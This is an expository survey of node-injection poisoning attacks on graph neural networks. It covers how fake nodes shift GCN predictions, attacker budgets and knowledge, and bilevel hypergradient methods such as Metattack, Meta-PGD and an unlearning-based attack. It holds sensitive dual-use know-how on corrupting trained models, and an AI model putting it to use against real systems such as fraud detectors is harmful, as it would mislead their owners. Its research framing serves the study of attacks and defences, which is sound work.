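# Poisoning graph neural networks with injected nodes: alternating optimisation of edges and features

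## How a graph neural network learns, and what an attacker who adds nodes can change

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that classifies the members of a network from their own attributes and those of their neighbours. In node injection poisoning, an attacker adds fake members to the network, links them to real ones and invents their attributes before the owner trains the model, so that the trained model misclassifies real members. Links are either present or absent, while attributes can often take any value in a range. Many attackers therefore use alternating optimisation, in which they improve the links with the attributes held fixed, then the attributes with the links held fixed, and repeat.

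Attackers have a financial motive to change a model's output when a classification is worth money. *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes fraud detection on a graph whose nodes are users and whose edges are transactions between them. A fraudster would profit from changing how the model classifies an account.

### Classifying papers by their neighbours

Most research on these attacks uses citation networks. In Cora, a standard example, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are 5,429 citations. Each paper has a feature vector of 1,433 zeros and ones, which record whether the paper contains each word in a fixed vocabulary. Each paper also has a label, which is one of seven subject areas. Node classification is the task of predicting the missing labels.

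The usual victim is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two of the $n$ nodes share an edge, and let $X$ hold one row of $d$ features per node. A two-layer GCN computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A}XW^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

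Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, and the diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's degree (its number of edges) plus one. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours'. The trained weights $W^{(0)}$ then mix the features, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the second layer sums and mixes again. Softmax turns the scores into a probability for each class.

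The averaging does a lot of the work. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) compared a two-layer GCN with an ordinary two-layer network that ignores the edges: the GCN classified 79.8% of nodes correctly, the ordinary network 55.9%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, suspected that the ReLU between the layers contributes little, and removed it. The two weight matrices then multiply into one, and the model shrinks to

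$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW).$$

Accuracy on citation and social networks stayed comparable. This linearised form helps attackers because it shows directly how an edge or a feature enters a node's score. In *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020) plan their attack on this form, without the softmax, and then use the result against a full GCN. A stand-in model like this is called a surrogate, and the model under attack is called the victim.

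### One added neighbour, worked by hand

For a single node $i$ with degree $d_i$, one round of averaging is

$$\bar{x}_i = \frac{1}{d_i+1}\,x_i + \sum_j \frac{a_{ij}}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}\,x_j,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. Take three papers P, Q and R, each linked to the other two, and a vocabulary of only two words. All three papers contain the first word and lack the second, so each has features (1, 0). Every weight in the formula is 1/3, and the averages remain (1, 0) however many rounds the model runs.

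An attacker now adds a fake paper F with features (0, 1) and a single link, to P, which raises P's degree from 2 to 3. When P is updated, its own features have a weight of 0.25, those of Q and R have 0.289 each, and F's have 0.354. F counts for more than either real neighbour because the formula divides each neighbour's weight by the square root of one more than its degree, and F has only one edge. P's features are (0.827, 0.354) after one round and (0.883, 0.265) after two. Q and R have no link to F, but they end at (0.876, 0.102) because the second round passes on what P received from F in the first.

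Suppose the weights make the first number the score for class 1 and the second the score for class 2. P is still safely in class 1. Five fakes like F would move it to class 2, as would a single fake whose second feature is slightly over 3.33 instead of 1, if the data allow such values. If F also links to Q and R, any value above 3 moves all three papers to class 2. The feature value an attack needs therefore depends on the links, which is a reason to be wary of choosing one before considering the other.

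### Homophily

Averaging over neighbours helps a classifier only when neighbours are alike. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to have similar features or labels, and it has two common measures.

The simpler measure of a node's homophily is the share of its neighbours that have the same label as the node. *GANI* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 0.88 for Cora, 0.91 for Citeseer and 0.89 for Pubmed, computed over the largest connected part of each citation network.

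An attacker does not have all the labels, so Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, use features instead. They compare a node $u$ with the weighted sum of its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(u)$:

$$h_u = \mathrm{sim}(r_u, X_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(u)}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}X_j,$$

where sim is a similarity measure such as the cosine. In the toy graph P starts with a homophily of 1. The fake paper with features (0, 1) and one link lowers it to 0.82, and a version strong enough to flip P, with features (0, 3.4), lowers it to 0.38. F's own homophily is 0 in both cases. Strong attacks tend to leave this kind of trace, and defenders can use it to find them.

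### Training on a handful of labels

Everything so far held the weights fixed. Training chooses them, by minimising the cross-entropy loss on the set $V_L$ of nodes whose labels $c_v$ are known:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}} = -\sum_{v\in V_L}\ln Z_{v,c_v}.$$

Kipf and Welling used only 20 labelled papers per class, which on Cora is 140 papers, about 5% of the total. Training also used the features of every paper and all the citations, which is why this is called semi-supervised learning.

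An unlabelled node has no term of its own in the loss, but it still affects the loss because its features pass through $\hat{A}$ into the predictions for labelled nodes up to two links away. This gives an attacker a second route to the target. A fake node next to a labelled paper changes the loss and therefore the weights, which may change the prediction for a paper too far away for the fake node's features to reach.

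In the transductive setting, which Kipf and Welling use, the test nodes are part of the graph during training and only their labels are hidden. In the inductive setting, the owner trains a model on a graph without the test nodes and applies it to them later, as a social network might do to classify users who joined after training. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) chose the inductive setting for the standardised tests of attacks and defences in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, because a defender who saw all the legitimate nodes during training can memorise them and recognise any new node as fake. Memorisation doesn't help against fake nodes that were already in the graph during training.

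### Poisoning and evasion

A poisoning attacker adds fake nodes before the owner trains the model, whereas an evasion attacker adds them after training, when the weights are fixed. The toy calculation above was an example of evasion. To turn it into poisoning, one would have to retrain the model after adding F and check whether P still flips under the new weights.

Wang, Luo and colleagues explain that the transductive setting leads an attacker towards poisoning because the test nodes are part of the training graph. Changing the surroundings of a test node also changes the training data, so the attack must still work after the model is retrained. This makes the search for the best fake nodes a bilevel problem, an optimisation that contains a second optimisation, the victim's training.

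Researchers disagree about whether poisoning or evasion is the more realistic threat. Fang and colleagues call poisoning more realistic and more difficult. Zheng and colleagues say that the common case in practice is a model already trained and deployed in secret, and they test only evasion. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) favours poisoning on the ground that it does more damage. Poisoning is presumably more realistic against a company that retrains every month on its whole user graph, including any accounts registered in the meantime, than against one that trains once on vetted data.

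Zheng and colleagues also object to the requirement, usual in work on poisoning, that the poisoned graph look like the original. A defender who has the original can train on it, and one who does not has nothing to compare the poisoned graph with. They were writing about attacks that edit existing edges, and I think only part of their objection applies to injected nodes. A growing network may have no clean copy that includes its newest legitimate members, and a fake node can look odd next to the other nodes in the same graph, even to a defender who does not have the original.

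### Adding nodes instead of editing them

The first attacks on GNNs, from 2018 onwards, were modification attacks, which added or removed edges between existing nodes or changed those nodes' features. An injection attack only adds new nodes and edges, leaving the existing ones unchanged. The earliest example appears to be from Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), who describe their paper, *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, as the first on the subject. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) followed with NIPA, a poisoning attack, in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning*. Wang, Luo and colleagues then introduced AFGSM, a faster method for attacking single targets. Hundreds of teams later entered a competition on the evasion version at the 2020 KDD conference.

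Injecting nodes is easier for an attacker than altering existing edges. To change someone else's friendships on a social network, an attacker has to break into their account or the company's database, whereas anybody can register new accounts and send friend requests. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) argue in *TDGIA* that the same is true of citations, since nobody can easily alter the reference list of a published paper, but publishing a fake paper is comparatively easy.

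This argument rests on plausibility, and it fits some networks better than others. A friendship needs the other person's consent. Sun and colleagues assume that users tend to accept requests because they want social influence, which will be true of only some users. A fake paper can cite a real one without anyone's consent, and because Kipf and Welling treat citations as undirected, that citation connects the two papers in both directions even though the real paper never cites the fake one.

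Injection may also be the stronger attack. Chen and colleagues proved that against a fixed linearised GNN with no defence, an optimal injection attack does at least as much damage as an optimal modification attack whose budget is equal or larger. The idea of the proof is that wherever a modification attacker would add an edge between two real nodes, an injection attacker can place a fake node between them and tune its features to do at least as much damage. However, the modification budget counts changed edges and features, while the injection budget counts whole nodes, each of which brings several edges and a full feature vector. The theorem also concerns evasion, so it does not establish that injection is stronger for poisoning.

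### The injected graph and its budget

With $m$ fake nodes, the new adjacency and feature matrices are

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & B^\top \\ B & C \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\mathrm{fake}} \end{bmatrix}.$$

The attacker cannot change $A$ or $X$. The block $B$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, holds the edges from fake nodes to real ones, $C$ holds the edges among the fake nodes, and $X_{\mathrm{fake}}$ holds their features. Some attacks, including the one by Fang and colleagues, leave $C$ empty. Edges between fake and real nodes still change the normalised version of $A$. In the toy graph, the link to F raised P's degree and so reduced the weight of P's real neighbours.

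An attacker who adds 27 fake nodes to Cora, equal to 1% of its papers, can choose among 73,116 possible edges to real papers, 351 possible edges between fake nodes, and 38,691 feature entries. A budget limits how many of these the attacker may use, and every group of researchers sets it differently.

| Source | Nodes and edges | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Cheng and colleagues | One cap on all nonzero entries of $B$, $C$ and $X_{\mathrm{fake}}$ together | 0 or 1, counted under the same cap |
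| Sun and colleagues | A cap on the total number of added edges | Not part of the optimisation, which covers edges and labels |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | A cap on the total number of added edges | As many words as the average real node, and no pair of words that never occurs together in a real one |
| Fang and colleagues | Each fake node copies the degree of a random real node, up to twice the average | As many nonzero entries as the average real node |
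| Zheng and colleagues, on their version of Cora | 20 fake nodes (60 against the full test set), up to 20 edges each | Any value from −0.94 to 0.94 |

These choices affect what an attack can do. Under a single shared cap, adding an edge counts the same as adding a word. Zheng and colleagues' fake nodes can have five times as many edges as the average real node, which has 3.84, while Fang and colleagues don't allow this because such nodes would stand out. The limit on feature values matters as much. In the toy graph, a single fake node needed a value above 3, so a cap of 1 would have forced the attacker to add more nodes.

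### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the victim model, including its trained weights. A black-box attacker does not know the model but, as Zheng and colleagues define it, still sees the entire graph, its features and the training labels, and may query the model a limited number of times. The attacker trains a surrogate model on these data, designs the fake nodes against it, and hopes that the attack also works on the victim.

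It is generous to assume that an attacker who can only register accounts sees the entire graph. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) defines a stricter setting, in which the attacker knows the true labels of only a small subset of test nodes and has to train the surrogate on those. Terms such as "white-box" are also used loosely. *PEANUT* (2026) lists NIPA as a white-box attack, but in the published version of NIPA by Sun, Wang and colleagues, *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, the attacker works with a simulated classifier because attackers usually cannot access the real one.

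Attackers normally lack the labels of the nodes they want misclassified, so they cannot directly measure how many they have succeeded on. Sun and colleagues suggest either maximising the model's loss on the labelled training nodes, in the hope that the errors carry over to the unlabelled ones, or using a model's own predictions in place of the missing labels. Attacks also differ in scope, as NIPA is designed to lower accuracy across the whole graph, AFGSM changes the predicted class of one chosen node, and *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (2023) targets all the nodes of one class.

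### Whether the fake nodes carry labels

In the poisoning attacks of Fang and colleagues and of Wang, Luo and colleagues, the fake nodes have no labels used in training, so they influence the weights only through their neighbours. In the attack of Sun and colleagues, the attacker chooses a label for every fake node and the nodes join the training set, so the victim model learns directly from false examples.

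They also tested how much the choice of labels matters by running NIPA with optimised labels and with random ones. On Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, a GCN trained on the clean graph classified 85.4% of test nodes correctly. With fake nodes equal to 10% of the real ones, accuracy fell to 72.1% with random labels and to 69.8% with optimised labels. The gap of about two points is smaller than the standard deviation of either result over five runs, so most of the drop in accuracy in that experiment came from something other than optimising the labels.

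Whether an attacker can set labels depends on where the labels come from. Someone who submits a fake paper may well be able to choose its subject area. A fraudster can't tell a bank which accounts are low-risk, so the unlabelled version of the attack is more believable there.

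## The bilevel problem: computing an attack through the victim's training

A poisoning attacker has to choose the fake nodes before the victim's weights exist, and the choice affects what those weights will be. Write $G'=(A',X')$ for the graph with the fake nodes in it and $\theta$ for all the weights of the model. The attacker's bilevel problem is then

$$\min_{B,\,C,\,X_{\mathrm{fake}}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(G',\theta^*(G')\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*(G')=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(G',\theta).$$

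The inner problem, on the right, is the victim's ordinary training on the poisoned graph. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses fake edges and features within the budget to minimise the attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}$, which falls as the trained model gets worse. The obvious candidate for this loss is the negative cross-entropy on the unlabelled nodes.

Trial and error is impractical because, with 27 fake nodes on Cora, finding the best first edge would take 73,467 training runs, one for each possible edge. A single gradient calculation can instead estimate how a small change in any edge or feature entry would affect the attack loss after training.

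Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, applied this calculation to GNNs. They treated the graph as a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training, such as the learning rate, and used existing methods for tuning hyperparameters. The gradient of a loss after training with respect to a hyperparameter is a hypergradient (they call it a meta-gradient). Muñoz-González and colleagues had poisoned simple linear classifiers in a similar way in 2017, but reported little success against deep networks.

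By the chain rule, the hypergradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_{G'}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}}{\partial G'}}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{\left(\frac{d\theta^*}{dG'}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{training effect}}.$$

The direct effect is the change in the predictions with the weights fixed, as when the fake paper F shifted P's average in the toy graph. An evasion attacker needs only this effect. The training effect is the change that comes through the weights. It contains the matrix $d\theta^*/dG'$, which has a row for every weight and a column for every edge or feature entry the attacker could change. For 27 fake nodes on Cora and a linearised surrogate with 10,031 weights, this matrix has over a billion entries. Attackers can get the training effect in two ways without writing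 the matrix down.

### Unrolling the training run

Training by gradient descent is a chain of small steps, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(G',\theta_t)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Every step is a differentiable function of the graph, so an attacker can differentiate the whole chain. For one step,

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dG'}=(I-\alpha H_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{dG'}-\alpha M_t .$$

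Here $H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, and $M_t$ is the matrix of mixed second derivatives with respect to the weights and the graph. $M_t$ describes how a change to the graph alters the current training step. The factor $(I-\alpha H_t)$ carries the effect of earlier steps forward.

To avoid the huge matrix, the attacker works backwards. The forward run stores the weights after every step. The attacker then starts from the vector $v_T=\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}/\partial\theta_T$ and a running total $g$ equal to the direct effect, and for each step from the last to the first computes

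$$g\leftarrow g-\alpha M_t^\top v_{t+1},\qquad v_t=(I-\alpha H_t)\,v_{t+1}.$$

At the end, $g$ is the hypergradient. Each backward step multiplies a second-derivative matrix by a vector, and automatic differentiation software can do that without building the matrix. According to *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms* (2023), such a backward pass takes no more than about five times the computation of the forward run in typical applications.

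Differentiating through training is usually criticised for its memory use. Storing a run of $T$ training steps for a model with $W$ weights takes memory proportional to $TW$. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes checkpointing, which stores the weights only at intervals and recomputes the steps between them when the backward pass needs them. This reduces memory to the order of $W\sqrt{T}$ but adds computation.

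For small graphs and simple surrogates, the adjacency matrix takes more memory than the stored training run. On Cora, the matrix has 7.3 million entries, while a hundred steps of the linearised surrogate require storing about a million numbers. Zügner and Günnemann let the attacker add or remove an edge between any two of $N$ nodes, which takes memory of order $N^2+TW$ and time of order $TN^2$. They put the limit of their attack at roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. An injection attacker needs gradients only for the fake nodes' rows, which in the example above cover about a hundredth as many possible edges.

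### Implicit differentiation

The other method ignores the path that training took and looks only at where it ended. At the optimum the training gradient is zero, and it has to be zero again after the attacker changes the graph slightly and the victim retrains. Differentiating this condition gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dG'}+M=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{dG'}=-H^{-1}M,$$

with both matrices taken at $\theta^*$. Putting this into the chain rule leaves

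$$\nabla_{G'}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}}{\partial G'}-M^\top v,\qquad\text{where } v \text{ solves}\quad Hv=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}}{\partial\theta}.$$

The attacker does not store the training run, so memory does not grow with $T$, but the attacker must solve for $v$. A direct solution takes on the order of $W^3$ operations, about a trillion for the Cora surrogate. Iterative solvers such as conjugate gradient need one Hessian-vector product per iteration. *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (2020) finds that unrolling and iterative implicit methods take similar time, but unrolling usually needs more memory. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, describe two approximations that take less computation. One cuts off the series $H^{-1}=\sum_k(I-H)^k$ after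 a few terms, and the other replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, which discards all curvature information.

The derivation holds only if the training loss is twice differentiable and its Hessian at the optimum is invertible. On Cora, the Hessian has no inverse unless the loss includes an extra term. The seven class probabilities add up to one, so each of the 140 labelled papers can contribute at most six independent directions to the surrogate's Hessian, and at most 840 of the 10,031 directions have any curvature. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, supplies the missing curvature.

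The method also assumes that training has reached its optimum. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) notes that earlier attacks of this kind on regression models had to train until the gradient vanished every time they needed a hypergradient, so it unrolls a shortened run instead. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) reports a non-graph case in which the model under attack runs a short optimisation on each input. Implicit gradients did worse there than unrolled ones because they describe the end point of a longer optimisation that the model never performs. However, Liao and colleagues found that their implicit method, which uses a structured approximation of the curvature, consistently beat unrolling on their tasks. The better choice may depend on how close the inner optimisation gets to convergence, which a poisoning attacker has to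 guess about the victim.

### The first-order shortcut

The option that needs the least computation is to ignore the training effect. The attacker trains the surrogate on the current graph, freezes its weights and uses the direct effect as if it were the whole gradient. The attacker then doesn't need to store the training run or compute second derivatives. *HeteroHBA* (2025) still uses this approach for a backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training graph and later attaches it to the nodes to be misclassified. It trains the surrogate for a number of steps, then updates the network that generates the triggers while treating the surrogate's weights as constants.

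A backdoor attack loses much less from this than an attack whose fake nodes work mainly by corrupting the victim's trained weights, because the backdoor's trigger is also present at test time and acts on the prediction directly.

### An example with one weight

Suppose the model has a single weight $\theta$ and the attacker controls a single data point $p$. The training loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-p)^2$, so a fully trained model ends at $\theta=p$. The attacker wants the trained weight to be $-1$ and therefore minimises $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$. Currently $p=1$, training starts from $\theta_0=0$, and the step size is 0.1.

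Each training step closes a tenth of the gap between $\theta$ and $p$. After $T$ steps,

$$\theta_T=(1-0.9^T)\,p,\qquad \frac{d\theta_T}{dp}=1-0.9^T,$$

and the gradient of the attack loss with respect to $p$ is $(\theta_T+1)(1-0.9^T)$. After one step that is $1.1\times0.1=0.11$. After ten steps it is $1.651\times0.651$, or about 1.08, and at full convergence it is $2\times1=2$.

| How the attacker computes the gradient | Result |
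|---|---|
| First-order shortcut, any number of steps | 0 |
| Train for one step, unroll it | 0.11 |
| Train for ten steps, unroll all ten | 1.08 |
| Train fully, unroll only the last ten steps | 1.30 |
| Train for ten steps, use the implicit formula there | 1.65 |
| Train fully, unroll everything or use the implicit formula | 2 |

The shortcut gives zero because $p$ affects the attack loss only through training. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) lists unrolling the last few steps of a long run among the standard approximations. This compromise gets the final weight right but underestimates how strongly that weight depends on $p$. The implicit formula, applied after ten steps, has the opposite fault.

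All the nonzero answers have the correct sign, so an attacker who takes small steps would move $p$ in the right direction but stop in the wrong place. An attacker who plans for ten training steps would settle on $p=-1.54$, which puts $\theta$ at $-1$ after ten steps, but a victim who trains to convergence would end up at $\theta=-1.54$.

A more serious problem arises when the attacker has to choose between changes. Suppose we add a second weight that the model learns ten times more slowly, with training loss $\tfrac12\times0.1\,(\theta_2-p_2)^2$, and let the attack loss be $\theta_1+2\theta_2$. After full training, changing $p_2$ affects the attack loss twice as much as changing $p_1$. Ten-step unrolling gives gradients of 0.65 for $p_1$ and 0.19 for $p_2$, and $p_2$ has the larger gradient only from the 69th step. Short unrolling thus favours changes that the model picks up quickly, even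 when others would have a larger effect after full training. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix also gives the wrong order here, with gradients of 1 and 0.2. An attacker who is limited to a few edges and picks them by the size of their gradients can therefore choose the wrong ones.

### Choosing a loss without the test labels

Without the true labels of the unlabelled nodes, the attacker needs a substitute for the natural attack loss. Zügner and Günnemann compare the same two substitutes that Sun and colleagues suggest. One is the negative training loss, $-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}$, since a high training error tends to carry over to the unlabelled nodes. They point out that an overfitted model can have a low training loss and still do badly on new nodes, so maximising the training loss overlooks attacks that leave the labelled nodes correctly classified.

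The other substitute uses pseudo-labels, which are the predictions of a surrogate trained on the clean graph. On Cora-ML a GCN misclassifies 16.6% of nodes, so a surrogate of similar quality would get about one pseudo-label in six wrong. For those nodes the attack may push the victim towards the correct class. The surrogate still trains only on the real labels, and the pseudo-labels enter only the attack loss.

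Cross-entropy is a questionable measure of damage. Suppose the victim already misclassifies a node, giving the correct class a probability of 0.1. Lowering that probability to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the loss but changes no prediction. In a two-class problem, lowering the correct class's probability on another node from 0.55 to 0.45 adds only 0.2 but makes the prediction wrong. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can therefore use much of the budget on nodes the victim already misclassifies.

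Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, therefore recommend losses based on the margin, which is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. A node is misclassified when its margin is negative. The plain margin works well for attacking a single target. The average margin over a whole test set has the same weakness as cross-entropy, because the attacker can keep lowering the margin of a node that is already misclassified. Applying tanh to the margin flattens it at both ends and concentrates the gradient on nodes near the decision boundary. Another version uses the difference between probabilities instead of raw scores, which also limits how much any one node can contribute.

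### Metattack

Zügner and Günnemann's attack, generally known as Metattack, combines these parts. It is a modification attack, which adds and removes edges between existing nodes, but later work on poisoning GNNs borrows heavily from it. The attacker first trains the surrogate to get pseudo-labels. In each cycle after that, the attacker resets the surrogate to new random weights, trains it for 100 steps on the current graph, computes the hypergradient by unrolling all 100 steps, and makes the permitted edge change with the highest score. Changing 5% of the edges in Cora-ML takes about 400 cycles. The attack is black-box and makes no queries to the victim.

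They tested the poisoned graphs on newly trained models, with 10% of the nodes labelled. The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after each attack had changed 5% of the edges. PolBlogs is a network of political blogs without node features.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| First-order shortcut | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
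| Hypergradient, negative training loss | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Hypergradient, pseudo-labels | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Hypergradient, true labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

The first-order shortcut has almost no effect, and another of their experiments explains why. They poisoned Cora-ML by changing 25% of the edges, then swapped weights between the clean and the poisoned graph. Weights from clean training still classified 83% of nodes correctly on the poisoned graph, compared with 85% on the clean one. Weights from poisoned training classified only 52% correctly on the clean graph. Nearly all the harm came through the weights, and the shortcut leaves out that effect.

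Knowing the true labels helped the attacker surprisingly little. Pseudo-labels did better on Cora-ML, about as well on Citeseer and slightly worse on PolBlogs, so keeping the test labels from the attacker does little to protect the victim. The ranking of pseudo-labels and the negative training loss is less firm than it appears in the table. When the attack changed 10% of the edges, the negative training loss did more damage than pseudo-labels on Cora-ML (37.3% against 34.5%) and PolBlogs, but less on Citeseer.

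The experiments on shorter training are hard to reconcile with the one-weight example. Zügner and Günnemann conclude that unrolling only ten steps can weaken the attack considerably, and on PolBlogs it did, with the GCN's error falling from 22.5% to 17.4%. On Cora-ML, however, the ten-step version did more damage than the full one, with an error of 29.7% against 24.5%. A hypergradient is valid only for tiny changes, and adding or deleting an edge is a large change, so a more accurate hypergradient need not lead to a better choice of edge. Short unrolling is a known source of bias, but an attacker has to test its effect on a given graph.

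They also tried a heuristic that sums the direct gradients of the loss at every training step. It doesn't differentiate through the steps, so it doesn't need to store the training run. With the negative training loss, it raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML to 21.8%, practically the same as the full hypergradient with that loss. It did better than the hypergradient on Citeseer (31.9% against 30.3%) and clearly worse on PolBlogs.

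Another test on Citeseer let the attacker change features as well as edges, picking whichever change had the highest score. With changes limited to 10%, the GCN's error was 37.2%, compared with 38.6% when the attacker changed only edges. The paper attributes the difference to counting feature and edge changes equally toward this limit, although a changed edge probably does more harm.

### Meta-PGD

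Metattack makes the edge change that looks best at each step and has no planned way to revisit it. Mujkanovic and colleagues kept the hypergradient but replaced this one-at-a-time selection with projected gradient descent, which adjusts many candidate edges together as fractional values, pulls them back within the budget after each step, and samples whole edges at the end. They report that this method, Meta-PGD, is often stronger than Metattack. In their attacks on the whole test set, either Metattack or Meta-PGD was usually the most damaging poisoning method when used with a tanh or probability margin loss.

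These calculations are delicate. Training the attacker's surrogate with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam can make Metattack stronger. Meta-PGD sometimes stalls unless it starts from a graph that another attack has already perturbed. Numerical problems, such as division by very small numbers, can make a model look robust when the attack is just weak. In experiments, attacks computed through the training run almost always did more damage than designing an evasion attack and then retraining on the result, which supports the extra work of computing the hypergradient.

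### The pull towards labelled nodes

Hypergradient attacks concentrate their changes on pairs of one labelled and one unlabelled node. Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, counted the changes to each type of node pair when attackers perturbed 5% of the edges in Citeseer with 10% of its nodes labelled. Metattack made an average of 177.5 changes between a labelled and an unlabelled node, 4.5 between two labelled nodes, and 0.5 between two unlabelled nodes, even though pairs of unlabelled nodes make up about 81% of all pairs. Three later hypergradient attacks had the same pattern. Projected gradient descent without the hypergradient made 121.5 of its roughly 180 changes between unlabelled nodes.

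The cause is that the matrix $M_t$ in the unrolled formula contains derivatives of the training loss, and only labelled nodes have a term in that loss. In a two-layer model, an edge has no training effect if both its ends are more than two links from every labelled node. Yoon and colleagues measured both parts of the hypergradient and found that the direct effect was similar for all kinds of edge, while the training effect was far larger for edges that touch a labelled node. When they removed the training effect by fixing the surrogate's weights, the changes became more even and the attack became weaker.

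They regard the imbalance as a flaw that keeps the attacker from finding useful edges. Their method, Metacon, adds a term to the surrogate's training loss that covers the unlabelled nodes. This term is smaller when the surrogate's predictions for a node are similar in the original graph and in a randomly altered copy. With 5% of edges changed, the better of Metacon's two versions lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 75.3%, compared with 76.9% for Metattack and 83.6% with no attack. On Citeseer the figures were 63.9%, 65.9% and 73.9%, and on Cora-ML the gain over Metattack was under one percentage point.

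These gains are small for a change that opens up four fifths of the search space. The victim learns only from the labelled nodes, so an attacker who wants to corrupt the weights has good reason to work near them. Spreading changes evenly also doesn't make an attack effective by itself. The projected gradient attack spread its changes widely but left accuracy on Cora at 83.7%, no lower than on the clean graph.

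An attack that injects unlabelled fake nodes will probably show the same tendency and favour linking them to labelled papers. If the fake nodes have labels and join the training set, as in the attack of Sun and colleagues, all their edges touch a labelled node, so the distinction between edges that do and edges that don't matters much less.

### Two meanings of "bilevel"

Papers on injected nodes use "bilevel" for two different problems. In poisoning, the outer level optimises the graph and the inner level trains the victim. In some work on evasion, the trained model is fixed, and the outer level chooses the fake nodes' edges while the inner level finds the best features for those edges.

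When edges and features serve the same attack loss, nesting them is a way of organising one search, and the best nested solution is also the best joint one. If the features are already optimal for the current edges, and no limit on feature values gets in the way, the attack loss has zero slope in the features. A small change to an edge then has no first-order effect through the features, so the attacker can ignore their response without first-order error. In poisoning, the levels have conflicting aims, because the victim minimises a training loss while the attacker tries to make the outcome bad. Ignoring the victim's response is the first-order shortcut that failed in the table above. An attack that poisons with both edges and features contains both kinds of nesting.

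"Alternating" also has two meanings. Mujkanovic and colleagues mention a poisoning method by Xu and colleagues that alternates between updating the graph and updating the model's weights, and say that it was weaker even than retraining on an evasion attack. *HeteroHBA* also calls its method alternating in this sense. Neither case is evidence about alternating between edges and features, which doesn't specify how the attacker handles the victim's training.

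### Fake nodes that do their damage when deleted

*Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) adds a deletion step after training to the inner problem. Privacy laws such as the European GDPR let people demand the deletion of their data, and retraining a model after every request takes a lot of computation. Owners can instead use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights so that the model behaves roughly as if it had never seen the deleted nodes. The attacker injects labelled fake nodes, lets the owner train a model that works normally, and then asks for the fake nodes to be removed. The attacker designs these nodes so that deleting them severely degrades the model.

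The attacker does not know which unlearning method the owner uses, and approximates it by a single gradient step from the trained weights $\theta_{\mathrm{inj}}$:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{un}}\approx\theta_{\mathrm{inj}}-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{keep}}-\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{keep}}$ is the loss on the labelled nodes that stay, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}$ is the loss on those that are deleted, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The step makes the model worse on the fake nodes and is meant to preserve its performance elsewhere. The attacker differentiates through this step and takes the trained weights as given, which avoids the computationally heavy part of the usual hypergradient. A single step approximates a full training run poorly, but it is a more reasonable approximation of deletion, which is meant to be a small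 correction to a trained model.

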